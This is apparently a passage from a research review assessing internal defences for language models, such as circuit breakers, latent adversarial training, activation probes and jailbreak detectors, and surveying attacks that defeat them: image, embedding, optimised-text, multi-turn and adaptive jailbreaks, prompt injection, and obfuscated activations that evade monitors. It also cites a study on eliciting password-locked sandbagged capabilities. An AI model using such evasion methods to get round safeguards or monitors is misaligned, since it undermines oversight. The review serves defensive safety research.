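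The table gives their results on Llama-3-8B. The first three rows are StrongREJECT scores out of 100, where lower is safer, and the last row is the share of harmless but sensitive requests that the model refused.

| | Original | Targeted LAT | Chen, Wang and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 29.8 | 4.5 | 2.2 |
| Requests in other languages | 10.0 | 4.2 | 3.5 |
| Requests disguised as code | 22.3 | 19.2 | 8.3 |
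| Harmless requests refused | 10.0% | 38.4% | 19.5% |

The protection from targeted LAT carried over fairly well to other languages but hardly at all to requests disguised as code, so, like that of circuit breakers, it depends partly on the form of a request. More varied perturbations helped a good deal, but Chen, Wang and colleagues caution that adding vectors to a state explores only nearby states, while real jailbreaks may follow more complicated paths.

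### Effects on the refusal direction

Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, examined what the untargeted version does inside Llama-2-7B-chat. They compared the model's states for harmful and harmless instructions. Two main directions accounted for about 74% of the variation in the differences between these states after LAT, compared with 54% in the original model and 49% after embedding training.

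They then removed each model's own refusal direction. The LAT model still refused 16.9% of harmful requests, the original model 20.4% and the model with embedding training 38.1%. Embedding training therefore made refusal harder to remove, but LAT did not, though the difference between the LAT and original models is small enough to be chance. The LAT model's direction also worked best for disabling refusal in the other two models.

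A more concentrated refusal signal could help or hurt robustness across input channels. It may be easier to find and apply to images, as D'Incà and colleagues did with ordinary refusal directions. But an image that shifts the model's internal states along those two directions could disrupt most of the refusal mechanism at once. Abbas and colleagues tested only text inputs, on one model.

### Versions for images and text

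*Adversary-Aware DPO* (Weng, Lou and colleagues, 2025) also adapts the method to vision-language models, training LLaVA-1.5-7B on 200 harmful image-text pairs. It builds on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one answer over another while comparing it with a fixed reference copy. The one-stage version uses an adversary only during this training, while the two-stage version first trains the reference copy against an adversary as well. The researchers tested perturbing either the image's pixels or the model's internal states at four layers.

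| Training | Optimised images | Harmful image-text pairs | Text jailbreaks with an image | General ability (MM-Vet) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.0% | 55.1% | 42.0% | 29.9 |
| DPO without an adversary | 33.0% | 8.8% | 9.6% | 28.9 |
| One stage, pixels | 8.5% | 3.4% | 9.1% | 28.9 |
| One stage, internal states | 31.5% | 23.1% | 14.9% | 28.9 |
| Two stages, pixels | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 24.2 |
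| Two stages, internal states | 2.0% | 0.0% | 2.2% | 25.1 |

The one-stage version that perturbs internal states did worse than the one that perturbs pixels on all three kinds of attack, and worse than DPO with no adversary on two of them. Perturbing internal states therefore doesn't automatically give broader protection. Weng and colleagues suggest that this version overfitted to particular internal patterns. The two-stage versions were far more robust but lost some general ability, and it made little difference whether they perturbed pixels or internal states.

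In *Adversarial Training for Multimodal Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks*, Lu, Pang and colleagues (2025) train the image projector to produce similar vectors for an image before and after an attacker alters it. They then train the projector and language model together against attacks on both images and text. In the radius argument, this reduces how far altered pixels can move the internal states, but doesn't necessarily remove the offset that all images share. On LLaVA, attack success rates fell from 36% to 4% for instructions written inside pictures and from 32% to 16% on a second set of image attacks, while accuracy on ordinary tasks fell from 55% to 53%.

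Both methods work well on images, but they use harmful examples from the image channel, so their results don't show that training on text alone would have been enough.

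## Tests of internal defences on images and function calls

Researchers have to train an internal defence on one channel and attack it through another to find out whether it needs separate training for each channel. Few have done this. More often, they train the defence on examples from every channel before testing it.

### Circuit breakers trained on text and attacked with images

Rando and colleagues ran the most direct test on Chameleon-7B, the smaller of the two Chameleon models. They trained circuit breakers into it using only text, then attacked it with images and with text. In the image attacks, the model received each of the 80 harmful requests as typed text with an accompanying picture, and the picture only had to stop the model from refusing.

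Each picture started as an ordinary image. Over 500 steps, the attack used the model's gradients to change the pixels so that the model became more likely to begin its answer by agreeing to that particular request. There was no limit on how distorted the picture could become. Rando and colleagues used both versions of their tokenizer shortcut, one through image tokens and the other straight to embeddings, and used GCG as the text attack. They ran all these attacks afresh on the defended model, which is a harder test than reusing images made for the original model.

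| Attack | Success, original model | Success, circuit breakers | Refusals, original model | Refusals, circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5% | 1.3% | 77.5% | 81.3% |
| Image, via image tokens | 71.3% | 0.0% | 13.8% | 66.2% |
| Image, via embeddings | 70.0% | 3.8% | 16.3% | 64.6% |
| Text (GCG) | 63.8% | 10.0% | 22.5% | 37.5% |

Circuit breakers trained without images stopped image attacks at least as well as they stopped text attacks. This is good evidence that a defence can work on a new input channel without separate training, at least in an early-fusion model.

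This transfer may have been fairly easy, though, because Rando and colleagues left out requests whose harm depends on combining a picture with text. The model therefore always read the harmful request as text, the form used in circuit-breaker training, and it also answered in text. The experiment does not show what would happen if the harmful meaning were in the picture itself.

The image attacks also appear to have been weaker than they could have been. In a separate test, Rando and colleagues optimised single images on 20 other requests and then used each image on all 80. One of these universal images succeeded on 72.5% of requests against the original model and 10.0% against circuit breakers. Images tailored to each request should do at least as well, since the universal image is always one of the options, but they reached only 3.8%. The optimisation must have missed images that work,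 so 0.0% and 3.8% understate how vulnerable the model with circuit breakers is to images.

The attack's objective probably contributed to this. It rewarded only a compliant opening, but circuit breakers can let the model start to comply and then disrupt the rest of the answer. Rerunning the attack on the defended model used the new weights but kept the same objective, so the attack was only partly adaptive. Rando and colleagues suggest that future attacks could use objectives that take the model's activations into account.

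Circuit breakers often made the model produce gibberish, which the automated judges sometimes mistook for harmful answers. Rando and colleagues therefore did not count an answer from the defended model as a success if it contained more than 15 special characters, excluding common punctuation. That seems reasonable, but it could also have discarded a harmful answer that contained computer code. They report no test of how well the defended model handled ordinary requests, which matters because a model that produces gibberish too readily would also score well against attacks. With only 80 requests, an attack that worked 3.7% of the time would fail on all of them in about one experiment in 20.

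None of these problems accounts for a fall from about 70% to almost nothing, but they do mean that the 0.0% figure doesn't establish complete coverage.

### What the image attacks cost

Image attacks on the original Chameleon were more successful than text attacks and took less compute. A successful attack of either kind took about 100 steps. At each step, the image attack ran 1,024 image tokens through the model once forwards and once backwards, for a total of about 100,000 token operations in each direction. GCG, the text attack, optimised only 20 tokens but tried 512 candidate replacements at every step, so it needed about a million forward operations and relatively few backward ones. Counting a backward operation as three forward ones, Rando and colleagues put the total at the equivalent of 400,000 forward operations for an image and 1,060,000 for text. They had not tuned either attack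 for efficiency.

Image attacks transferred poorly to other models. Images optimised on Chameleon-7B never worked on Chameleon-30B, and they succeeded 10.0% of the time on LLaVA-1.6, compared with 8.8% for requests with no attack. The best GCG text optimised on Chameleon-7B reached 41.3% on LLaVA-1.6. The efficiency of image attacks therefore mainly helps attackers who can download the model they want to attack.

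### Text-only unlearning

Chakraborty and colleagues tested transfer in adapter-based models, and some of their attacks did put the harm in the picture. Their training minimises

−0.5 · L_harm + L_refuse + L_keep.

L_harm is high when the model is unlikely to give a harmful answer. It has a minus sign in the loss, so training makes such answers less likely. L_refuse falls as a stock refusal becomes more likely. L_keep measures how much the model's output on harmless text differs from the original model's. In text-only unlearning, all three terms use only text examples.

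The table shows the share of LLaVA-1.5-7B's answers that the safety classifier Llama Guard labelled unsafe. Jailbreak in Pieces pairs manipulated images with harmless-sounding text, and miniJailbreakV collects image-and-text attacks from several sources. FigStep, one of the training sets, consists of pictures of written requests.

| Training | Harmful text | Jailbreak in Pieces | miniJailbreakV | Training time |
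|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.2% | 75.7% | 37.5% | |
| Unlearning, text only | 6.0% | 7.5% | 1.8% | 2.2 hours |
| Unlearning, FigStep images | 11.1% | 28.5% | 21.0% | 14.7 hours |
| Refusal training, FigStep images | 15.1% | 61.1% | 38.2% | 13.7 hours |
| Refusal training, varied image attacks | 9.8% | 7.9% | 6.8% | 14.3 hours |

Text-only unlearning beat every method that used images, and it took about a sixth of the time. The model answered questions about ordinary pictures as accurately as before (68.5% against 68.2%). However, its replies to harmless text were rated lower (0.31 against 0.49) by a program that scores how much people would like an answer.

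Chakraborty and colleagues conclude from this that adding images to unlearning brings no benefit. Their comparison is too uneven to show that, because FigStep is a small collection of one kind of picture, while the text data cover a wide range of harms. Variety could therefore explain the whole difference in results. Refusal training improved greatly when it used a varied set of image attacks, which fits this explanation. They also say that the range of harms covered matters more than whether the data include images. A fair test would present the same requests as text and as images.

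The follow-up by Balaji and colleagues suggests that the transfer is also narrower than these figures imply. The 0.4% success rate of image attacks after text unlearning and the later recovery of much of the behaviour both come from pictures of written requests. The 0.4% rate is for FigStep, which has one standard style, while the recovery came from 90 new images in 11 styles, including role play and other languages. A model can therefore resist requests written into a picture in one style and fail on others.

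How much harmful behaviour came back is uncertain. The 58–69% that Balaji and colleagues report counts every answer without a standard refusal phrase, including some that were nonsense. Llama Guard flagged between 16.3% and 39.4% of answers as unsafe, depending on the model, but three people who checked a sample found that it had missed 74% of the unsafe answers given after unlearning. The true rate probably lies between the two counts, and even 16.3% is far above 0.4%.

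To find where the transfer happened inside the models, Balaji and colleagues also ran the unlearning on images with adapters in different places and tested it on text. Changing the language model affected the results on text, but changing only the image encoder, or only the parts that connect it to the language model, did not. This supports the idea that a defence should sit in the layers that all channels share.

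A second measurement, which compared each model's internal states before and after unlearning on text, is less encouraging. It used a similarity score that equals 1 when nothing has changed. In LLaVA, the success rate of image attacks fell from 86% to 1%, yet the states for harmful images still scored 0.95. Unlearning had apparently changed how the last layers turned those states into answers, but left most of the states in place. This is close to what Zou and colleagues say about refusal training, and it would help explain why a different style of picture could bring the behaviour back. The explanation can't be complete, though, because InstructBLIP's states changed earlier and more, and the new pictures still worked about as well on it as on LLaVA.

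To remedy this, Balaji and colleagues estimated which parts of the language model most affect behaviour in the other channel, and restricted the unlearning to those parts. Llama Guard then flagged none of the answers to the new pictures, though 47.1% of LLaVA's still lacked a refusal phrase. The method needs a small sample of inputs from the other channel to choose the parts. It never trains on that sample, but developers would still have to collect one for every channel they add.

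### Circuit breakers trained on images and function calls

Zou and colleagues tested circuit breakers on images several months before the Chameleon experiment, using LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral-7B. They also tested circuit breakers on function calls, which are structured instructions from a model to software, for example to send an email. The table shows how often the models complied with harmful requests. The "safety prompt" is a written instruction to refuse unsafe questions.

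| Test | Original | Safety prompt | Circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests with ordinary images | 77.4% | 12.0% | 2.3% |
| The same requests with optimised images | 91.0% | 96.2% | 14.3% |
| Harmful function calls, requested directly | 58% | 29% | 8% |
| Harmful function calls, forced | 82% | 78% | 14% |

The image tests used 133 requests that each included a picture and referred to it, and the answers were labelled by hand. Circuit breakers reduced compliance under attack by 84% relative to the original model, while scores on two tests of ordinary image tasks stayed within half a point. By comparison, the safety prompt worked well on ordinary images but not at all on optimised ones. Circuit breakers kept most of their effect under attack, but the model still complied with about one request in seven. It complied with 22.9% of requests about illegal activities and none of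 those about hate speech.

The attack could change each pixel by at most 32 steps on a scale of 255. Researchers often set such a limit so that the altered picture still looks normal, but a user who wants a harmful answer doesn't need it to. Rando and colleagues set no limit. Without one, an attacker might do better than 14.3% against LLaVA-NeXT.

Zou and colleagues trained the defence on images as well as text. To make the image examples, they took photographs from a public collection, had a model describe them, and had an uncensored language model write harmful requests and answers to go with the descriptions. They then alternated between text and image examples during training. None of the pictures was adversarial, so the experiment shows that protection trained with ordinary photographs extends to manipulated ones. But they did not train a text-only version of the same model for comparison,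 so it is unclear whether the image examples were essential or helped at all.

The same problem affects the function-call results. Zou and colleagues built a training set of harmful function calls and added it to the text examples, then tested Llama-3-8B on 100 new requests. In the forced tests, the software made the model begin its answer with the name of the function, much like a prefilling attack. The paper reports reductions of 84% and 83% against the two baselines in these tests, although the rounded rates in its table give 83% and 82%. The model's score on a standard test of ordinary function calling rose slightly, from 74.8 to 76.0.

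Function calls are also outputs. In every test, the user asked for the harmful action, and no tool returned content for the model to read. The experiment therefore supports using circuit breakers against harmful actions as well as harmful text, but it doesn't test tool outputs as an input channel.

### A detector that needed separate settings for images

D'Incà and colleagues had to correct the refusal directions they took from text before these worked well on images. Azov, Rivlin and Shtar (2026) had a similar difficulty in *SALLIE* with a detector that learns from both text and images.

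SALLIE decides whether an input is an attack before the model writes anything:

1. It stores the internal states that about 65,000 labelled examples produce at their last token. The examples include text and images, jailbreaks and prompt injections, and harmless inputs.
2. For a new input, it finds the k stored states most similar to the new one at each layer and computes the fraction that came from attacks.
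3. It averages these fractions over a range of layers and flags the input if the average reaches a threshold.

For example, if the fractions at three layers are 0.8, 0.6 and 1.0, the average is 0.8, and a threshold of 0.65 would flag the input.

Azov and colleagues compared sharing the settings between models, recalibrating only the threshold for each model, and recalibrating everything. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of attacks the detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. A perfect score is 1.

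| Model | Input | Shared settings | New threshold | All settings new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5 | Text | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Phi-3.5 | Images | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Gemma-3 | Text | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Gemma-3 | Images | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Gemma-4 | Text | 0.62 | 0.79 | Not tested |
| Gemma-4 | Images | 0.68 | 0.98 | Not tested |

On Phi-3.5 and Gemma-4, a new threshold was enough to make detection on images nearly perfect, so the information needed for detection was already there. On Gemma-3, a new threshold did not improve detection on images, and only a full recalibration helped. The detector did poorly on a fourth model, SmolVLM2, at every setting tested.

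"Shared" here means shared between models. Every version had separate settings for text and images. Azov and colleagues did not test a single setting for both, but the fully calibrated values suggest that it would work badly. On Phi-3.5 the threshold was 0.65 for text and 0.06 for images, while on Gemma-3 it was 0.61 for text and 0.95 for images. Other settings differed too, so the thresholds aren't strictly comparable, but developers evidently can't apply the same correction to every model. On Gemma-3, the layers in the first half of the model worked best for text and those in the second half worked best for images.

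Despite good average results, the fully calibrated detector also missed every attack in one test group on Gemma-3. The group consisted of 140 prompt injections that Azov and colleagues had turned into pictures of text, in a format that the stored examples did not include. The detector caught all of them on Phi-3.5, and on Gemma-3 it missed only 1% of another set of visual injections. When the researchers averaged Gemma-3's internal states over all positions instead of using the last token, the miss rate on the 140 fell to 24%. The internal states therefore contained useful information about most of these attacks, but the detector had been reading the wrong position. However, the same change made the detector flag more than 80% of harmless text inputs.

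Azov and colleagues chose thresholds that kept false alarms to at most 0.1% on their validation data, but the fully calibrated Phi-3.5 detector flagged 11% of harmless images in the test data. Because the attacks came from existing collections, these results don't show how well the detector would work against someone trying to evade it.

SALLIE needed separate settings for the two channels even though it had examples from both, so it gives little support to the idea that developers can add a channel without collecting data for it. The detector *OmniGuard* did better, working on each kind of input after training on the others.

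### Activation probes in deployed models

Companies now use probes on internal states in commercial models, and two companies have published detailed tests. Neither set of results compares images or audio with text, but one shows how a probe can fail when only the format of a text input changes.

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained probes on the internal states of Gemini 2.5 Flash to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. The training data contained short prompts and conversations with several turns, but no very long prompts. The table shows the share of attacks that each of three kinds of probe missed.

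| Test | Linear probe, averaged | Attention probe | Sliding-window probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short prompts | 13.7% | 10.0% | 8.6% |
| Very long prompts | 99.1% | 87.9% | 3.0% |
| Conversations with several turns | 63.3% | 35.9% | 26.3% |
| Known jailbreaks | 70.5% | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories | 47.6% | 43.4% | 42.5% |

In the long prompts, a harmful request was hidden before, after or among large amounts of code. The linear probe scores every token and averages the scores, so harmless tokens can outweigh the harmful ones. If 1,000 harmful tokens score 10 each and 900,000 harmless ones score −1 each, the average is about −0.99, and the prompt looks harmless. The attention probe learns to give some tokens more weight, but this didn't help enough across hundreds of thousands of tokens.

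The sliding-window probe computes a weighted average over each run of 10 tokens and keeps the highest, so a short harmful passage counts in full however much text surrounds it. Kramár and colleagues also reduced the attention probe's misses to 1.3% by training it on long prompts, but that training cost 22 times as much. A better probe design can therefore sometimes replace training data for a new format.

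The sliding-window probe missed a quarter of the attacks in conversations with several turns, even though it was trained on such conversations. It missed a far larger share of the attacks that another model had rewritten as stories. Kramár and colleagues also asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to classify the prompts itself. It did better than the probe but still missed 20.7% of the stories. The researchers write that their methods don't significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

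These findings matter for tool outputs and stored memory, which often reach the model as long text. A probe can miss nearly all the harmful content in such text because it makes up only a small fraction of the whole, even when there is no modality offset.

Anthropic's probes, by contrast, keep monitoring the model's activations while it writes. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that detects help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe uses the activations to score the exchange as each token appears, with smoothing so that one odd token doesn't trigger it. If the score is high enough, a second language model also scores the exchange, and the final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times that model's. In a month of trials on real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of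 exchanges to the second model, and the whole system flagged 0.05%.

People trying to break the system spent an estimated 1,736 hours on about 198,000 attempts. They found one attack that got substantially detailed answers to most of the eight target questions, and none that did so for all eight. This is much closer to an adaptive test than the fixed collections Azov and colleagues used. At the rate for Anthropic's previous system, the same number of attempts would have produced about 3.7 such attacks, so an improvement is plausible, but the evidence is based on very few successful attacks. Any improvement would also come from the combination of the probe and the separate language model. On a fixed set of about 7,000 earlier jailbreak exchanges, the combination did better than either alone, and Cunningham and colleagues found that the mistakes of the two were more independent of each other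 than those of two external classifiers.

Probes that read the model's answer should depend less on the input channel than the Gemini probes, which read only the input in these tests, because the answer is text whichever channel the request used. Cunningham and colleagues don't break their results down by input channel, so it is still unknown how much of this advantage remains in practice.

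## Attacks that defeat these defences without a second channel

An internal defence can make the number of channels irrelevant only if developers can identify the harmful internal states and the defence blocks all of them. Text attacks alone can test this, because if one gets a harmful answer from a defended model, text can reach at least one harmful state that the defence doesn't block. Since mid-2024, researchers have run many such attacks on circuit breakers and a few on latent adversarial training (LAT), with high success rates against both.

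### Attacks on the input vectors

Zou and colleagues reported that embedding attacks succeeded 15.7% of the time against Mistral-7B with circuit breakers and 9.6% against Llama-3-8B with circuit breakers. In *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, Schwinn and Geisler (2024) used an embedding attack that succeeded on 100% of requests against the same two models. Embedding attacks require the model's weights.

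They changed three things about the original attack, without tuning any of them. A different optimiser and starting point raised the success rates to 57.2% and 51.7%. They then had the model write 20 answers to each request during the attack and counted a success if any was harmful, which brought both rates to 100%.

Counting only the best of 20 answers gives the judge more chances to raise a false alarm. If it wrongly flagged 2% of harmless answers, it would flag at least one of 20 about a third of the time. Schwinn and Geisler checked a sample by hand and found one false alarm, on a request where other answers had really succeeded. They also found that three of 20 answers the judge had passed as harmless were harmful. So the judge's errors probably don't explain the result, but the answers may be less useful than the 100% success rate suggests. Simko and colleagues used a stricter judge,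 and their embedding attacks on Llama-3 still had three times the success rate that Zou and colleagues first reported.

The attack also succeeded every time against three models without circuit breakers. Because its success rate was 100% on every model, the test can't show whether one is safer than another, but it does show that the earlier low rates came from a weak search.

Schwinn and Geisler themselves call embedding attacks unrealistic for proprietary models, whose users can send only text or files. The threat is real for models with open weights, but anyone who has the weights can also retrain the model to remove the defence. Embedding attacks therefore matter here mainly as a worst-case test, which circuit breakers fail. The test does not show whether real inputs can reach the states that circuit breakers miss.

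Easley and Farquhar compared defences at several levels of attacker control between these extremes. On Gemma 2 9B, an attack limited to 60 real tokens, with up to ten tries per request, succeeded 57.1% of the time with no added defence, 22.2% with circuit breakers and 1.5% with the extended version of their own method, LIRA. When the attacker could choose embeddings freely, circuit breakers did barely better than no added defence. Easley and Farquhar also tested attackers who controlled only a fraction of the numbers in each embedding. Their method stopped more attacks when the attacker controlled all the numbers than circuit breakers did when the attacker controlled one in 32.

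Circuit breakers more than halved the attack success rate when the attacker had to use real tokens, so the 100% result doesn't make them worthless. But this benefit shrank quickly as the limits on the attacker loosened.

### Optimised text

In July 2024, a few days after the release of the circuit-breaker models, Thompson and Sklar published three short tests under the title *Breaking Circuit Breakers*. Their main attack used the model's weights and internal activations to choose the words of a prompt, but the prompt was ordinary text. They judged the model highly vulnerable to this attack, even when the prompt had to read fluently. *FLRT* (Thompson and Sklar, 2024), the paper that presents the attack, also reports that circuit breakers were not robust to it in initial experiments.

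In a second, simpler test, Thompson and Sklar changed the fixed compliant opening that attacks of this family usually push the model towards, and found that this was enough to get past the defence. They called this a moderate vulnerability. In the forum discussion that followed, one reader objected that they had chosen the opening on a single request and tested it on that same request. The reader argued that developers could easily train against other openings, and that what mattered was how much extra work the defence created for attackers. If attackers now needed four times as many runs for each success, the reader argued, that would be a very strong result for circuit breakers.

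Thompson and Sklar replied that the fourth opening they tried had worked, and that nobody had shown it was easy to train against all plausible openings. They also defended drawing conclusions from single cases, since robustness is a claim about the worst case. They are right that one genuine counterexample refutes the premise that a defence blocks every harmful state. But one example can't show how much of the space a defence covers or how much effort an attack takes, so the objection still holds for those questions.

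Their third test measured how often the model refused harmless prompts. On prompts designed to sound harmful, refusals rose from 4% for the original Llama-3 to 38.5% with circuit breakers. On 200 ordinary requests, they rose only from 5.5% to 9%, and Claude 3 Opus, a commercial model of the time, refused 20% of the same requests. Thompson and Sklar thought the defended model had become more sensitive to particular words. For instance, it refused to help someone get treatment for Covid when the request included the phrase "without breaking the law". Another reader pointed out that it also refused harmful requests in French, and some that contained no suspicious words, so it must recognise more than a list of terms. Still, a model that refuses more readily will do better against attacks even if it is no better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, so some of the reported robustness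 may have come from the increase in refusals.

An attack that aims for a compliant opening can get one and still fail, because the model may begin by agreeing and then give a harmless answer. In *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) kept GCG's search method but had it aim for answers that a judge rated as harmful. This attack also needs access to the model's weights.

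| HarmBench requests | GCG aiming for a compliant opening | GCG aiming for a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 35% | 73% |
| Llama-3-8B with circuit breakers | 2% | 23% |

For requests where ordinary GCG had worked against the undefended model, the search could start from harmful answers that model had already given. The attack had a 50% success rate against circuit breakers on these requests.

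The 2% rate therefore reflected the attack's goal as much as the model's robustness. The same judge guided the attack and scored the results, which may overstate the new method's success. The defended model also often began to stutter late in its answers. The table also shows that circuit breakers still cut the stronger attack's success rate by about two-thirds. Rando and colleagues' image attacks on Chameleon aimed for a compliant opening too, so their near-zero success rates against circuit breakers could also rise under a different goal.

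### Conversations with several turns

All the attacks so far need some access to the model's weights, if only to prepare the text. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) gave experienced testers only a chat window. The testers couldn't see probabilities or internal states, or edit the model's earlier answers. Each had up to 30 minutes per request, and up to three testers could try the same request independently.

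The targets included Llama-3-8B with circuit breakers, the same model with LAT, and Gray Swan AI's proprietary model Cygnet, which also uses circuit breakers. The test used 240 requests from HarmBench.

| Defence | Six automated attacks combined | Human testers | Average time per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers | 8.3% | 51.7% | 13.9 minutes |
| LAT | 10.0% | 75.4% | 17.3 minutes |
| Cygnet | 0.0% | 70.4% | 16.5 minutes |

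The first column counts a request as broken if any of the six attacks worked. Cygnet's 0.0% comes from its developers' own tests, which may have used different conditions. The human figures are more likely too low than too high, because each success had to be approved by a second person and then pass a check by a language model. That check excluded 11.6% of the approved attacks on circuit breakers.

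These results largely answer the objection that only unrealistic attackers succeed. They also show that automated tests are poor predictors of how well a defence holds up against people. Circuit breakers and LAT looked almost equally strong in automated tests but were 24 percentage points apart against human testers. Cygnet had the best automated score but did worse than ordinary circuit breakers against human testers.

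The gap between the columns has several causes, though. The human testers could send many messages and learn from each reply, while the automated attacks used a single message. Of the successful conversations, 91.6% took more than one turn, but no comparison group of testers was limited to one turn. Li, Han and colleagues also didn't test Llama-3 without an added defence, so their figures don't show how much either defence helped.

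Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues made that comparison in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*. They had a language model carry out Crescendo, a multi-turn attack that needs only ordinary access to the target, on ten requests with up to 20 attempts at each. The attack succeeded in 64.2% of attempts on Llama-3-8B and 54.2% with circuit breakers. The defence therefore prevented about a sixth of the successes, whereas in Zou and colleagues' single-turn tests it had prevented nine-tenths and left an average success rate of 3.8%. Its effect varied widely between requests. The success rate for one request fell from 55.6% to 7.1%, while the rate for another rose from 52.9% to 62.5%. A language model scored the attempts, and its scores sometimes differed from the researchers' own judgements of what counted as a success.

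They therefore carried out five further attacks by hand, checked that each had worked, and studied the model's internal states during the final, harmful answer. They trained a classifier on the states produced by Zou and colleagues' single-turn training examples. On examples not used in training, it identified the harmful ones with 99.9% accuracy. Then they repeatedly gave the model the same final answer, preceded each time by more of the conversation, and measured what share of the answer's tokens were classified as harmful.

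With the wording of the answer kept identical, the share usually dropped sharply once they included one earlier exchange, and it tended to keep falling as they added more. It rose again when they replaced the whole conversation with the bare request.

In these five cases, the representation behind a harmful output depended on the attack that elicited it, contrary to what Zou and colleagues had argued. An answer's internal states evidently depend on what came before it as well as on its own words. This makes it less likely that requests from different channels will lead to similar states once the model starts writing its answer.

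The number of turns doesn't seem to matter in itself, since the classifier gave nearly the same results when Bullwinkel and colleagues put the whole conversation into a single user message. They acknowledge that the classifier may have detected some other difference between conversations and single requests, rather than how the model represents harm. That would change the explanation but do little to help the defence, because circuit breakers were trained on the same single-turn examples. The evidence is still narrow, covering only successful attacks of one kind on two versions of one small model. Lu, Liu and colleagues showed with another multi-turn attack that training on conversations can close much of the gap, though it also increases refusals.

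### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

In the broadest test, *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. They chose the method they thought most likely to work against each defence and adapted it to that defence. The original evaluations of most of the defences had found attack success rates near zero, but most of the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time.

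A language model trained by reinforcement learning to attack circuit breakers succeeded on 100% of the HarmBench requests it tried. It learned to improve its attack prompts from feedback on how the target responded. Because the method works directly on text and doesn't need gradients from the target, this result is harder to dismiss than the 100% for embedding attacks. The researchers also checked by hand that the attacks weren't exploiting the scoring system.

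Two of the other defences, StruQ and MetaSecAlign, train models to ignore instructions hidden in data. The attacker against StruQ could write only in the data part of the input and aimed to make the model produce a fixed phrase instead of doing its task. The attack worked in every case. Against MetaSecAlign, the fixed attacks in AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks for agents, succeeded 2% of the time, while an adaptive search succeeded 96% of the time. Neither defence works on internal representations, so we can infer little about circuit breakers from these results. They show that the problem extends to prompt injection, and that a good score against fixed attacks is weak evidence of robustness there too.

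Separate detection models did no better. Adaptive attacks got past three of the four more than 90% of the time and past the fourth 71% of the time. In an online competition with over 500 participants, people found successful attacks in every scenario the researchers compared, while the automated search succeeded in 69% of them. The participants had an advantage in numbers, because a success by any one of them counted.

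Nasr and colleagues attribute the failure of circuit breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign to training on a fixed set of attacks. This explanation doesn't quite fit circuit breakers, which learn from harmful texts rather than attacks, but a fixed sample of harmful texts could cause a similar problem. Nasr and colleagues add that adversarial training is only known to give meaningful robustness when it searches for new perturbations during training. LAT does this, but they didn't test it. In other tests, both the human testers and Hu and colleagues' generated prompts defeated LAT on most requests.

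### How many internal states lead to harm

A successful attack proves that a defence misses some harmful states, but it doesn't show how many it misses or how they are arranged. *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (2024) reports that models can produce harmful output from internal states that detectors score as benign, which casts doubt on the assumption that harmful states form a "compactly describable set".

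Research on refusal gives some idea of the geometry. Earlier work had suggested that a single direction in activation space controls whether a model refuses. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for directions that control refusal and that can be removed without changing how the model handles harmless requests. In models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families they found whole cones of such directions, with up to five dimensions. A cone with N dimensions contains every combination

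λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N, with every λ at least 0 and not all of them 0,

where the b's are directions at right angles to each other. If north and east both control refusal and form a two-dimensional cone, then so does every direction between them. A detector that reads only the north direction would miss a change towards or away from the east.

They also found that two directions at right angles can still interact, because removing one may change how later layers respond to the other. This is another reason to be cautious about circuit breakers, whose rerouting loss treats a state as safe once it is at right angles to the original.

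*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 categories of refusal. The directions for different categories typically have cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs are almost at right angles. Yet steering a model along any of them produces much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. The categories appear to share a core set of features, while other features shape the style of each refusal.

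Five dimensions are few in a space of several thousand, and a developer who knew they were the right five could still monitor them all. But these studies concern the signal that makes a model refuse, which is only part of what an attacker has to overcome. Orgad and colleagues studied the production of harmful answers and found a compact set of weights that matter across several kinds of harm. A small mechanism can still operate from many different states, and nobody has yet measured how many there are.

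### Whether attacks have become costlier

The best argument for internal defences is that they make attacks harder even if they don't prevent them. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) gives evidence that such defences can be a real obstacle. The models in these experiments answer questions well only if the prompt contains a password. Without circuit breakers, a fixed change to the model's internal states recovered 99% of the hidden performance. With circuit breakers, the same method recovered −11%, meaning it made the model slightly worse, and even fine-tuning recovered at most 19%.

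In this case, however, rerouting had blocked access to the capability without erasing it. With the password, accuracy stayed within 0.04 of the original model's best, and removing the small set of weights that circuit-breaker training had added restored the original lock. That is less than Zou and colleagues hoped for, but it can be useful when attackers can't alter the model. The tests applied the same fixed changes to every input, whereas the embedding attacks that defeat circuit breakers find a different solution for each request.

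JBShield is a detector that checks a model's internal states for a toxic concept and a jailbreak concept, and raises an alarm only if both are strong enough. Its developers had reported an attack success rate of 0% in some settings. In *Revisiting JBShield*, Derya and Sunar (2026) built a white-box text attack that took the detector into account. On Llama-3-8B, it succeeded 46.2% of the time on average over five configurations, and 53.4% in the strongest. Recalibrating the detector didn't solve the problem, because an attacker still had to suppress only one of the two signals.

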